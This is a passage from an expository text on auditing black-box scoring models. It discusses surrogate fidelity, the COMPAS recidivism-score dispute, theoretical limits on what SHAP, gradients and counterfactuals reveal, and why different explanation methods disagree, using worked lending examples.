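The second surrogate looks better by either measure because it fits the common cases more closely, but it fits the rare ones worse. It agrees with the lender on 95% of cases but is wrong about every member of the remaining 5%, and its error for them is nearly 14 points, up from 5.

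The same thing can happen with real data. In Liu and Yang's stroke experiment, an analyst fitted a 42-term surrogate to each audited model. Eight of the models were logistic regressions, and in two of these the researchers had deliberately cut the predicted odds of a bad outcome by almost two-thirds for a subgroup of patients. The subgroups planted in the experiment held 6% to 13% of patients, and the analyst's surrogate had no terms designed to capture them. Its R² was still at least 0.968 for all eight logistic regressions.

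An auditor should therefore report fidelity for each group she cares about as well as overall. She can also examine the cases where f and g disagree, since she knows both f(x) and g(x) for every case. In a sample of 1,000 from the lender's second population, f and g would disagree on about 50 cases, and she would soon notice that all of them had high incomes and high debts. In a model with hundreds of inputs the pattern may be harder to see, and a subgroup missing from her sample can't show up.

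### Early methods for auditing closed models

Researchers were adapting these ideas to audits by 2016. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick replaced an input with a random draw from the population and measured how much the model's results changed, much as permutation importance does. They also changed several inputs together, because a decision may change only when two inputs do. They divided the joint effect among the inputs using the Shapley value, a year before SHAP appeared.

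Philip Adler and colleagues studied proxies in *Auditing Black-Box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016). Their method alters the other inputs until they no longer carry information about an attribute such as ethnicity, then measures how much accuracy the model loses on the altered data. For the lender, this would mean adjusting incomes until they no longer differed between ethnic groups.

Both methods require the auditor to submit altered cases. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed theirs for an auditor who cannot query the model and has only a file of past cases with their scores and outcomes. She fits two models to the same file:

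- The mimic model Ŝ learns to predict the recorded scores S, by minimising the average of (S(x) − Ŝ(x))².
- The outcome model learns to predict what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

Both models are sums of curves, like Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine, so for each input the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve from the score model's. Where the difference is positive, the scores are higher for that value of the input than the outcomes support. She may have to rescale the scores first if they do not rise evenly with risk. A Chicago police score, for example, hardly tracked risk below 350 but rose sharply with it above that.

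Tan and colleagues tested the method on models they knew something about. One was a formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It assigns 3 points to one circumstance of the stop and 1 point to each of two others. Using data from 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the mimic model recovered these points and gave zero to everything else. For the Chicago score, the police had said which 8 of 16 inputs the score used, and the mimic model showed no effect for the other 8, including race and sex.

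These successes depended on having the right inputs in the file. If the scores use an input that the file lacks, the mimic model may attribute its effect to a correlated input. Tan and colleagues therefore proposed a test for missing inputs. A missing input that affects the scores and also predicts outcomes should make both models err on the same people, so their errors should be correlated. The correlation was close to zero for three of the four scores they audited, and 0.10 to 0.13 for the fourth, COMPAS.

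### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of scores that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells it and keeps the calculations secret, so outsiders have had to work from recorded scores.

The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how the journalists then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression used race, sex, three age bands, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years to predict who would get a medium or high score.

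The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which ProPublica reported as a 45% higher chance of a medium or high score. The 45% applies to the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and was not arrested again. His estimated chance of such a score was 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black.

Race is not one of the 137 questions on the COMPAS questionnaire, as ProPublica reported, so the coefficient on race must reflect something else. COMPAS may use other answers that differ between Black and white defendants, or the regression may model its other inputs poorly, with the resulting error showing up in the coefficient on race.

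Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued for the latter explanation. ProPublica's regression grouped age into three bands and treated everyone under 25 alike, but COMPAS scores seem to fall steeply with age among the young. Black defendants in the data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. If they were also younger within each band, the regression would attribute some of the effect of youth to race. The 2018 preprint of the same paper had said that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, which the published version corrected to the three bands.

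To find the real effect of age, Rudin and colleagues didn't fit a surrogate to all the scores. They objected that such a fit, including the one by Tan and colleagues, would confuse age with questionnaire answers missing from the public data. Instead they assumed that the unrounded score is a sum:

score = f_age(age) + terms for age at first arrest, criminal history and survey answers.

They also assumed that at almost every age, someone in the data had the lowest possible value for all the other terms. The lowest score at each age then traces f_age, no matter how many inputs are missing. According to the vendor's guide for practitioners, the score was linear in age, so the lowest scores should have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve. For the general score, the reconstructed f_age falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. For the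 violence score, it falls about eight times as fast before age 22 as after 48.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted f_age and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.562 for the general score with a linear model. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

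This evidence seems weaker than it looks. The error fell in all eight comparisons. By a rough calculation, if defendants formed two equal groups and race were unrelated to the other inputs, a gap of about 0.22 points between the groups would account for the fall in error from 0.573 to 0.562. On the reconstructed curve, a four-year age difference has the same effect for a defendant under 33. Such a gap could come from survey answers that differ by race, one of the possibilities ProPublica's regression had left open.

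The missing answers are a serious gap. Apart from the two age variables, the general score uses up to 26 questionnaire items, and Rudin and colleagues had only 4 of them. For the violence score, they had 11 of 26. Tan and colleagues had the same problem. None of their mimic models, however flexible, came closer than about 2 points to the actual score on the 10-point scale. Adding 3,000 people made almost no difference, which suggests that the models lacked inputs rather than cases. Their mimic model, like ProPublica's regression, gave Black defendants higher scores than the outcomes supported, but it could not separate the effect of race from the effects of whatever was missing from the data.

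ProPublica's second finding doesn't depend on how COMPAS works. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. But these figures don't show what caused the gap. Rudin and colleagues showed this with a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. The rule doesn't use race, but its false positive rate was still about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants.

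### What the vendor replied

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion, objecting among other things that the regression was misspecified and that the analysis ignored differences in reoffending rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the regression had controlled for reoffending and that the gap remained. This addresses the objection about reoffending rates, but not the shape of the age effect, which Rudin and colleagues raised later.

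The company also disputed the reconstruction. In a reply quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker's *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), it called the formula in the practitioners' guide "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the description was an equation. They also took the reply as a sign that age may indeed enter the model through a curve, although the company did not publish one.

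The researchers had found only a weak link between COMPAS scores and criminal history, which they measured by counting charges. Northpointe also corrected this measure, saying that the scores use arrests. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared for criminal history too, and they now thought that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on it. Their original finding may therefore have come partly from counting charges, an error they could not have detected from the recorded scores.

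Northpointe added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the risk variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not have this access. They had found people with long records and very low scores, including a man with 15 earlier charges, one of them for attempted murder, who had the lowest possible violence score. They could not determine whether somebody had entered his data wrongly or the model had worked as intended.

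Query access would have settled some of these questions quickly. An auditor could have submitted one questionnaire 53 times, changing only the current age from 18 to 70 and keeping the age at first arrest at 18. The scores would have formed an ICE curve for age, without assumptions about the lowest scores. She could have varied the number of arrests in the same way, or entered the record of the man with 15 charges and compared the result with his recorded score. The effect of race is harder to test because COMPAS doesn't take race as an input. To measure how much the survey answers raise Black defendants' scores, she would need the answers that Black and white defendants gave, as well as access to the model.

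## How much does one explanation reveal about the model?

Even when a provider is honest and computes an explanation correctly, the recipient sees only a few numbers or one altered case, and many different models could have produced the same explanation. One way to measure what an explanation reveals is to ask which models it rules out.

### Three lenders, one explanation

The refused applicant in the earlier examples had a high income and high debts. He scored 30, and his SHAP values were +2.5 for income and −12.5 for debts. Suppose an auditor knows these numbers and knows that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, but hasn't seen the other three scores. Lenders that treat income in opposite ways fit everything she knows:

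| | Income makes no difference to him | Income helps him | Income hurts him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low debts | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| High income, low debts | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Low income, high debts | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| High income, high debts (the applicant) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| SHAP value for income | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| SHAP value for debts | −12.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The original lender is on the left. The lender on the right, with the same cut-off of 35, would have approved the applicant if he had earned less.

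The explanation still rules out many possible models. Let c be the score for low income and high debts. Given the SHAP values, the score for high income and low debts must be c + 30, and the score for low income and low debts must be 100 − 2c. One more query, for c, would therefore reveal the entire model. But the explanation alone does not determine c, and whether income helped this applicant depends on c.

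### Attributions and coin tosses

For more flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a feature attribution can leave such questions completely open. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's score minus the model's average score over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference case to the case being explained.

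Suppose a lender's score depends only on yearly income. An applicant who earns 50,000 euros scores 40, and the baseline consists of two reference applicants who earn 20,000 and 80,000 euros. If the reference applicants score 10 and 50 respectively, with straight lines between the three points, scores rise with income throughout; if they score 50 and 10, scores fall throughout. The reference applicants' average score is 30 in both cases, so completeness requires an attribution of 40 − 30 = +10 for income. If the lender also used other inputs, each through a separate term, the attribution for income would still be +10 by linearity.

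Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model combines the two, because the scores of distant reference cases can always be adjusted until the average gives that attribution. So two models can score everyone near the applicant identically and still produce very different attributions for him.

They then treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user presumes that scores rise with income near the applicant and wants to detect cases in which they fall. The test's specificity is the probability that she keeps the presumption when scores do rise, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when they fall. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that behave in the stated way. The theorem is

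specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two income models show why. Both give +10, so someone who sees only that number must respond to both in the same way. If she answers "falling" with probability r, her sensitivity is at most r and her specificity at most 1 − r, which is no better than she could do by tossing a coin.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some reference cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a single training example is enough. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes those that behave in the stated way near the case and consist of a few flat pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. The theorem still holds if there is a limit on how fast the score can change, as in the income example, where no score changes by more than one point per thousand euros.

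The proof also works only for inputs that can take more than a few values. It therefore does not strictly cover one of the paper's own examples, a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, because a trial either applies an eligibility criterion or doesn't. The researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. But interactions can cause the same problem with yes-or-no inputs, as they do for the three lenders.

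A user can accurately predict the effect of a very small change to an input from the gradient, because the gradient is the model's rate of change at that input. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the change, because both methods depend on how the model scores distant reference cases.

Worst-case results may be a poor guide to typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1, the attribution and the true slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, if n = 2 and the reference inputs have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs then differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. However, the result seems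 to hold only when the reference inputs average about zero, a condition missing from its statement. With n = 2 and every reference input equal to 0.8, the signs would differ for only about 2% of the models.

### Tests on trained networks

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three were collections of images. They explained 20 test cases per network and used the explanations for two tasks:

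- **Recourse:** would raising or lowering an input increase the model's output?
- **Spurious features:** does the output respond strongly to an input that perhaps shouldn't matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

They found the correct answers by querying the model directly. For each input, they made 20 copies of the case, spread that input's values around the original by up to 10% of its full range in each direction, and looked at the outputs. They then checked how often the attributions led to the same answers, using 40 different thresholds for how large an attribution had to be to count.

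SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough that the slope at the case was a good guide to how they behaved near it.

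I would not read the recourse results as pure evidence of missing information.

The test took a positive SHAP value as a sign that raising the input would help, but even in a linear model where higher income raises the score, anyone who earns less than average has a negative SHAP value for income. A user who knew the average income could correct for this. The results for Integrated Gradients suggest the same problem, since it generally did better when the reference case had the lowest value of every input, so that every real case lay above it, than when the reference case was the average. SHAP's poor performance on this task is therefore probably due partly to how the test interpreted the values. This problem does not affect the theorem, which covers every possible way of interpreting them.

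An auditor who runs the standard LIME software for tables with its default settings may not see the advantage LIME had in these experiments. The experiments drew LIME's altered copies from close to the case being explained, whereas the software draws them from the whole range of the training data.

For the tables, SHAP used up to 50,000 queries per case (100 baseline cases times 500 sampled sets of inputs), while the direct method that supplied the correct answers needed 20 queries per input. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model about it. They prove that this works if the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change. For example, if the output never changes faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90%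 sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

### When an explanation counts as informative

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution answers a particular question. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down the possible models at all. Their paper first appeared as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and now has the milder title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

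The recipient starts with a set of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The model's output for the applicant rules out every model that gives a different output. The explanation then rules out every remaining model for which it would be wrong. The explanation is informative if this last step lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set.

Rademacher complexity measures how easily a set of models can fit random labels. To compute it, we draw n cases at random and label each one +1 or −1 by coin toss. We then find the model in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and average how well it matches over many repetitions. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels gets 1, and a set containing a single model gets 0.

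When n = 1 and the models return only decisions, the complexity is the share of applicants whose decision is still unknown. For the lender with four equally common kinds of applicant, knowing that people with high income and high debts are refused leaves the decisions for the other three quarters unknown. The counterfactual explanation that the applicant would have received the loan with low debts reveals the decision for another quarter, so the complexity falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the explanation is informative.

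Now suppose income and debts can take any value. A counterfactual settles the decision for one exact combination of income and debts, which makes up a negligible share of all applicants. If the model could be any continuous function, it might decide differently for everyone else, even someone who earns one cent more. The complexity does not fall, so the counterfactual is not informative. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

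| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with a limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Any continuous or differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth, or a function that changes at a limited rate (if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score) |

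Someone who receives a gradient as an explanation learns nothing from it about other cases if they can't rule out tiny ripples in the model's score, because a ripple can change the gradient a lot while barely changing the score. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a straight line changes the score by at most 0.01 points but can change the slope by up to 10.

SHAP's failure is more surprising because it uses scores from much further away. But apart from the model's average score, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on cases that share at least one exact value with him, such as the same income. When inputs vary continuously, such cases are a negligible share of the total, and a deep enough tree can treat them differently from all the rest. The result holds even for additive models built from deep trees. For these models, SHAP correctly returns the height of each input's curve at the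 applicant's value, but the curve may jump immediately to either side.

### Conditions that make explanations informative

The same explanation can reveal much more if the recipient also knows a limit on how fast the model's slope changes. Suppose the explanation shows that a lender's score rises by 1 point per thousand euros at the applicant's income, and the recipient knows that this slope can change by at most 0.02 for each further thousand. Then an extra 10,000 euros must raise the score by between 9 and 11 points. Knowing only a limit on the slope itself would not make the gradient informative.

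A counterfactual reveals how the model treats similar cases if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose a counterfactual applicant scores 40, the cut-off is 35, and the score can change by at most half a point per thousand euros of income. The lender must then also approve everyone whose income is within 10,000 euros of that applicant's and who otherwise matches the applicant. A shallow tree with K levels can divide cases into at most 2ᴷ groups, so each group that an explanation accounts for leaves fewer groups in which the model could behave unexpectedly.

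Some explanations are informative without assuming that the model is simple, even for decision trees of any depth, because they cover a whole region of inputs. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 gives the model's decision for everyone who satisfies its rule. The closest counterfactual shows that everyone nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. However, practical search methods find a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest, and no finite number of queries can prove that an anchor on continuous inputs has no exceptions.

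A provider can also state the region in which an ordinary explanation holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose doing this in plain language. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan, and the counterfactual is to save 100 marks. The card adds that this advice holds for any savings above 100 marks as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants could invalidate it. They prove that a counterfactual with such a region of stability is informative. The region might still be too small to be useful, so the card has to give its size.

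Even stable SHAP values can mislead a reader about the effect of changing an input. In one heart disease example, the SHAP values for age rise with age among patients similar to the one in question, yet making this patient older lowers the predicted risk. This can happen because the SHAP values for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age. The proposed card therefore varies age alone for each of the 50 most similar patients and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. A wide gap between the two means the doctor should not read the SHAP plot as the effect of age. ICE curves show these same changes, so the most useful part of the card comes from querying the model directly, and an auditor with black-box access could produce it herself.

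### One counterfactual for a linear model

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, reach a much more encouraging result for an auditor who wants to know whether changing a particular input alone can change a model's decision. She submits cases, and a truthful provider returns each decision with an explanation. If the model is a linear classifier and the explanation is the closest counterfactual, she needs only one query.

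Suppose a lender ignores age and approves anyone for whom 2 × income − debts is at least 50, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 40 and is rejected. The closest approved case has an income of 34 and debts of 18. The changes, +4 and −2, are in the same proportion as the lender's weights, 2 and −1, and age stays the same because its weight is zero. The auditor can conclude that age never affects a decision. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn a linear classifier grows with the number of inputs.

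The result depends on using the ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. If the provider instead added up the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues do, but didn't rescale the inputs as they do, the closest case would have an income of 35 and unchanged debts. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that debts don't matter. An auditor who distrusts the provider would also have to check that no closer counterfactual exists, which can be computationally hard.

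Other explanations helped Yadav and colleagues less reliably. In the worst case, anchors give an auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves, because all the cases they cover may lie on the side away from the decision boundary. More typical anchors cut the number of queries by over half on a dataset of incomes. For decision trees, the researchers used the path of conditions the tree had checked as the explanation. The worst-case number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but on a credit dataset, auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes took an average of 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing.

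XAudit is consistent with the negative results because its auditor knows from the start that the model is linear. That assumption rules out almost every model before she makes a query, so the counterfactual only has to distinguish between linear models. It reveals the lender's whole rule, because it gives both the direction of the boundary and a point on it. If she could not assume linearity, the same counterfactual would establish only that the lender approves this one case and refuses everyone closer to the applicant than that case, and age might still matter for other people. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it covers attributions rather than counterfactuals and excludes linear models.

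### How far the theorems reach

Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce any tangible information from current local explanations unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. They find it hard to imagine such explanations being appropriate for audits.

This goes further than their definition supports. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative for deep trees because the exceptions could lie anywhere, including at the cases the recipient asks about. But she still learns that the model makes the same decision in 95% of cases drawn at random from the anchor's region. Direct queries are also uninformative under the definition. If the model could be a tree of any depth, the decisions on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants would not lower the Rademacher complexity, yet they would give the approval rate to within about three percentage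 points. So "not informative" means that an explanation does not establish how the model decides any particular untested case, though an auditor may still be able to estimate averages.

Models trained on real data are also rarely as erratic as the theorems allow. If the models' outputs had changed direction at every step, gradients and LIME could not have beaten guessing on several of the tables, and Liu and Yang's formulas could not have matched the stroke models so closely. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet measure how much information an explanation carries or identify which limits on a model would make explanations useful in practice.

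An auditor can't tell from an explanation alone whether a model is well-behaved. Knowing that it is a neural network or a large set of trees does not help much, since both can represent very irregular functions. A more specific fact may help a great deal. For example, if the developer has constrained the model so that the score never falls as income rises, the auditor knows the direction of the effect without any explanation. Without such a guarantee, she can resubmit the applicant's case with a range of higher and lower incomes, and a few dozen queries will usually show whether his score rises or falls as income increases.

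## Why do different tools explain the same decision differently?

For the refused applicant's income, the earlier examples gave a slope of +10, a SHAP value of +2.5 and a direct effect of 0. Such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

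Nearly all of them accepted that the raw numbers would differ, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are on different scales. They minded when the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One of them had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define six measures. Suppose that for one defendant, LIME's top three inputs are prior crimes (+), age (−) and sex (+), and SHAP's are age (−), prior crimes (+) and race (+).

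| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top inputs that both lists share | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared inputs in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Shared inputs with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared inputs with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of a chosen set of inputs, from −1 to 1 | Depends on the set |
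| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen inputs that both methods put in the same order | Depends on the set |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on models trained on COMPAS records, German credit data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Agreement was generally lower on the credit data, which has 20 inputs compared with 7 for COMPAS. On the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On the photographs, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top image patches.

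Feature agreement was relatively high on the COMPAS records, but this means little because the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Two lists of five drawn at random from those seven would share 71% of their entries on average.

Among the gradient-based methods, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. To see why, suppose a lender uses a linear model whose score is 2 × income − debts, in thousands of euros, and an applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 100. The gradients are +2 and −1, so income ranks first. Multiplied by the applicant's values, they become +60 and −100, so debts rank first. Both rankings are correct, but the first is based on how much an extra thousand euros would change the score,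 and the second on how much each amount contributes to it.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide in an audit because a surprising explanation may reveal a fault.

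The paper also reports that 86% of participants who had met the problem in their own work used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements, but that is only 12 of 14 people. The other two suggested using measures such as fidelity. But *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that measures of how well explanations match a model also disagree with one another on tabular data.

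### Sampling noise

LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, so running either tool twice gives slightly different numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation for a random forest that predicted from census data whether people earned over $50,000. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than Kernel SHAP. Part of this gap may be due to the number of queries, since Kernel SHAP used 60,000 per explanation and LIME 5,000. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also reports that SHAP was more stable than LIME on synthetic data.

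Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band and explained the same 120 cases again, without retraining the model. The SHAP value for age changed by more than its own noise under all six ways of forming the bands, but LIME's coefficient did so under only two. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class but had a change in the SHAP value larger than 95% of the changes caused by noise. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same.

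An auditor who runs each tool only once could easily mistake noise for a real difference between tools. More queries reduce the noise but can't remove all disagreement. Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or far more than earlier work recommended, and the methods still disagreed.

Randomly sampling the baseline cases also adds noise. For the lender with four kinds of applicant, scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If two auditors each draw 100 baseline applicants at random, their estimates of the average score will typically miss the true value of 40 by about 1.2 points, so their SHAP values for the same refusal will differ slightly.

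### Neighbourhood width

For the refused applicant, narrowing LIME's neighbourhood lowered the income slope from +10 to +4 and then towards 0. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues note in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* that LIME's fidelity also depends on the number of altered copies and on the penalty that keeps the surrogate simple.

The meaning of a LIME coefficient can depend on the software's settings. By default, LIME groups numerical inputs into ranges, and the coefficient measures the effect of being in the applicant's range. Patel turned this grouping off to avoid grouping ages twice, so the coefficient became a slope. The LIME coefficients in two audit reports may therefore be different quantities.

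### Choice of baseline

SHAP compares the applicant with other people, so its values depend on who those people are. For the same refusal by the lender with four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant compared with | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +2.5 | −12.5 |
| Approved applicants | +5 | −25 |
| Someone with low income and low debts | +10 | −20 |
| Someone with high income and low debts | 0 | −30 |
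| Someone with low income and high debts | 0 | 0 |

Debts remain the main reason in every row where there is anything to explain, but in other cases the main reason can change. Suppose the lender that scores 2 × income − debts approves scores of 50 or more, and an applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 40. Compared with an approved applicant who has an income of 40 and debts of 10, he loses 20 points on income and 10 on debts. Compared with one who has an income of 32 and debts of 5, he loses 4 points on income and 15 on debts. The lender could truthfully name either income or debts as the main reason for refusing him.

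*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with those who passed, and treats the group of inputs with the largest Shapley value as the leading candidate reason for refusal. The paper notes that the values can add up exactly even if the reference applicants are inappropriate, because the Shapley rule doesn't determine which applicants to use. If one group contains a customer's card balance, credit limit and the ratio between them, its value doesn't show which of the three to name as the reason.

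Changing the baseline doesn't always change the explanation much. In a credit-scoring example in *Do not explain without context* (2021), a baseline of only customers who had repaid gave results close to those for all customers, because the great majority had repaid.

### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, SHAP's explanation also depends on how it fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP, the version used in the examples so far, draws their values from the whole baseline, while observational SHAP draws them only from people who share the known values.

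Suppose a model's score is 10A. It ignores another input, B, but B always equals A in the population. Both are 1 for half of all people and 0 for the rest, so the average score is 5. For a person with A = B = 1, the expected scores are:

| What is known | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| A = 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B = 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The two versions of SHAP differ only when B alone is known. Interventional SHAP leaves A at its usual mix of 0s and 1s, so the expected score stays at 5. Observational SHAP uses the fact that anyone with B = 1 also has A = 1, so the expected score rises to 10.

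Averaging over the two orders, **interventional SHAP gives A 5 points and B 0**. Observational SHAP gives all 5 points to whichever input comes first, so **A and B get 2.5 each** on average. The model is a straight line with no interactions, so neither interactions nor sampling noise can explain the difference. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding where explanations agree, includes a similar example in which dependence between inputs is enough to cause disagreement.

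Now suppose B is a protected trait, such as ethnicity, and A is a proxy for it. Interventional SHAP shows that the formula does not use B, while observational SHAP shows that the output still carries information about B.

Interventional SHAP roughly fits the legal question of whether someone was treated worse because of a protected trait, which is called disparate treatment in US law and direct discrimination in EU law. Observational SHAP roughly fits the question of whether a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, which is called disparate impact in US law and indirect discrimination in EU law.

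Neither version settles the legal question, though. A company may have chosen the proxy deliberately, and some courts treat a perfect proxy as the trait itself. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council had offered free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule did not mention sex, but the UK's House of Lords ruled that the council had directly discriminated against a man.

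Observational SHAP isn't the best measure of disparate impact either. The average score is 10 for people with B = 1 and 0 for everyone else, and this gap is easier to interpret than a SHAP value of 2.5. SHAP values also shrink as the company adds redundant inputs. If ten inputs, including A and B, always have the same value, each gets only 0.5 points, although every person's score is unchanged.

Observational SHAP also can't detect whether a formula uses the protected trait directly:

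| Formula | Interventional (A, B) | Observational (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10A | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 10B | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 5A + 5B | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

All three formulas give every real person the same score. To distinguish them, the auditor has to submit inputs with A = 1 and B = 0, a combination no real person has. Interventional SHAP submits such inputs automatically, but an auditor with only a file of past scores cannot submit any. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that conflicts between accurate models also occur outside such artificial cases, based on a study of more than 20 public datasets, including German credit data and COMPAS.

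### Curves and causal assumptions

Partial dependence and ICE curves, like interventional SHAP, ignore the connections between inputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) argues that this can mislead people about what would happen if an input really changed, because other inputs might change with it.

In an example from Loftus and colleagues, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries S. Apart from random noise, the relationships are F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If P rises from 0.5 to 1, funding rises from 0.25 to 2 and the salary rises from 0 to 1. For a model that had learned the salary formula exactly, a partial dependence curve would hold funding fixed and show the salary falling by 0.75. Loftus and colleagues prove that such curves show only an input's direct effect. To show the total effect, an auditor has to supply a causal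 model that specifies which inputs affect which others.

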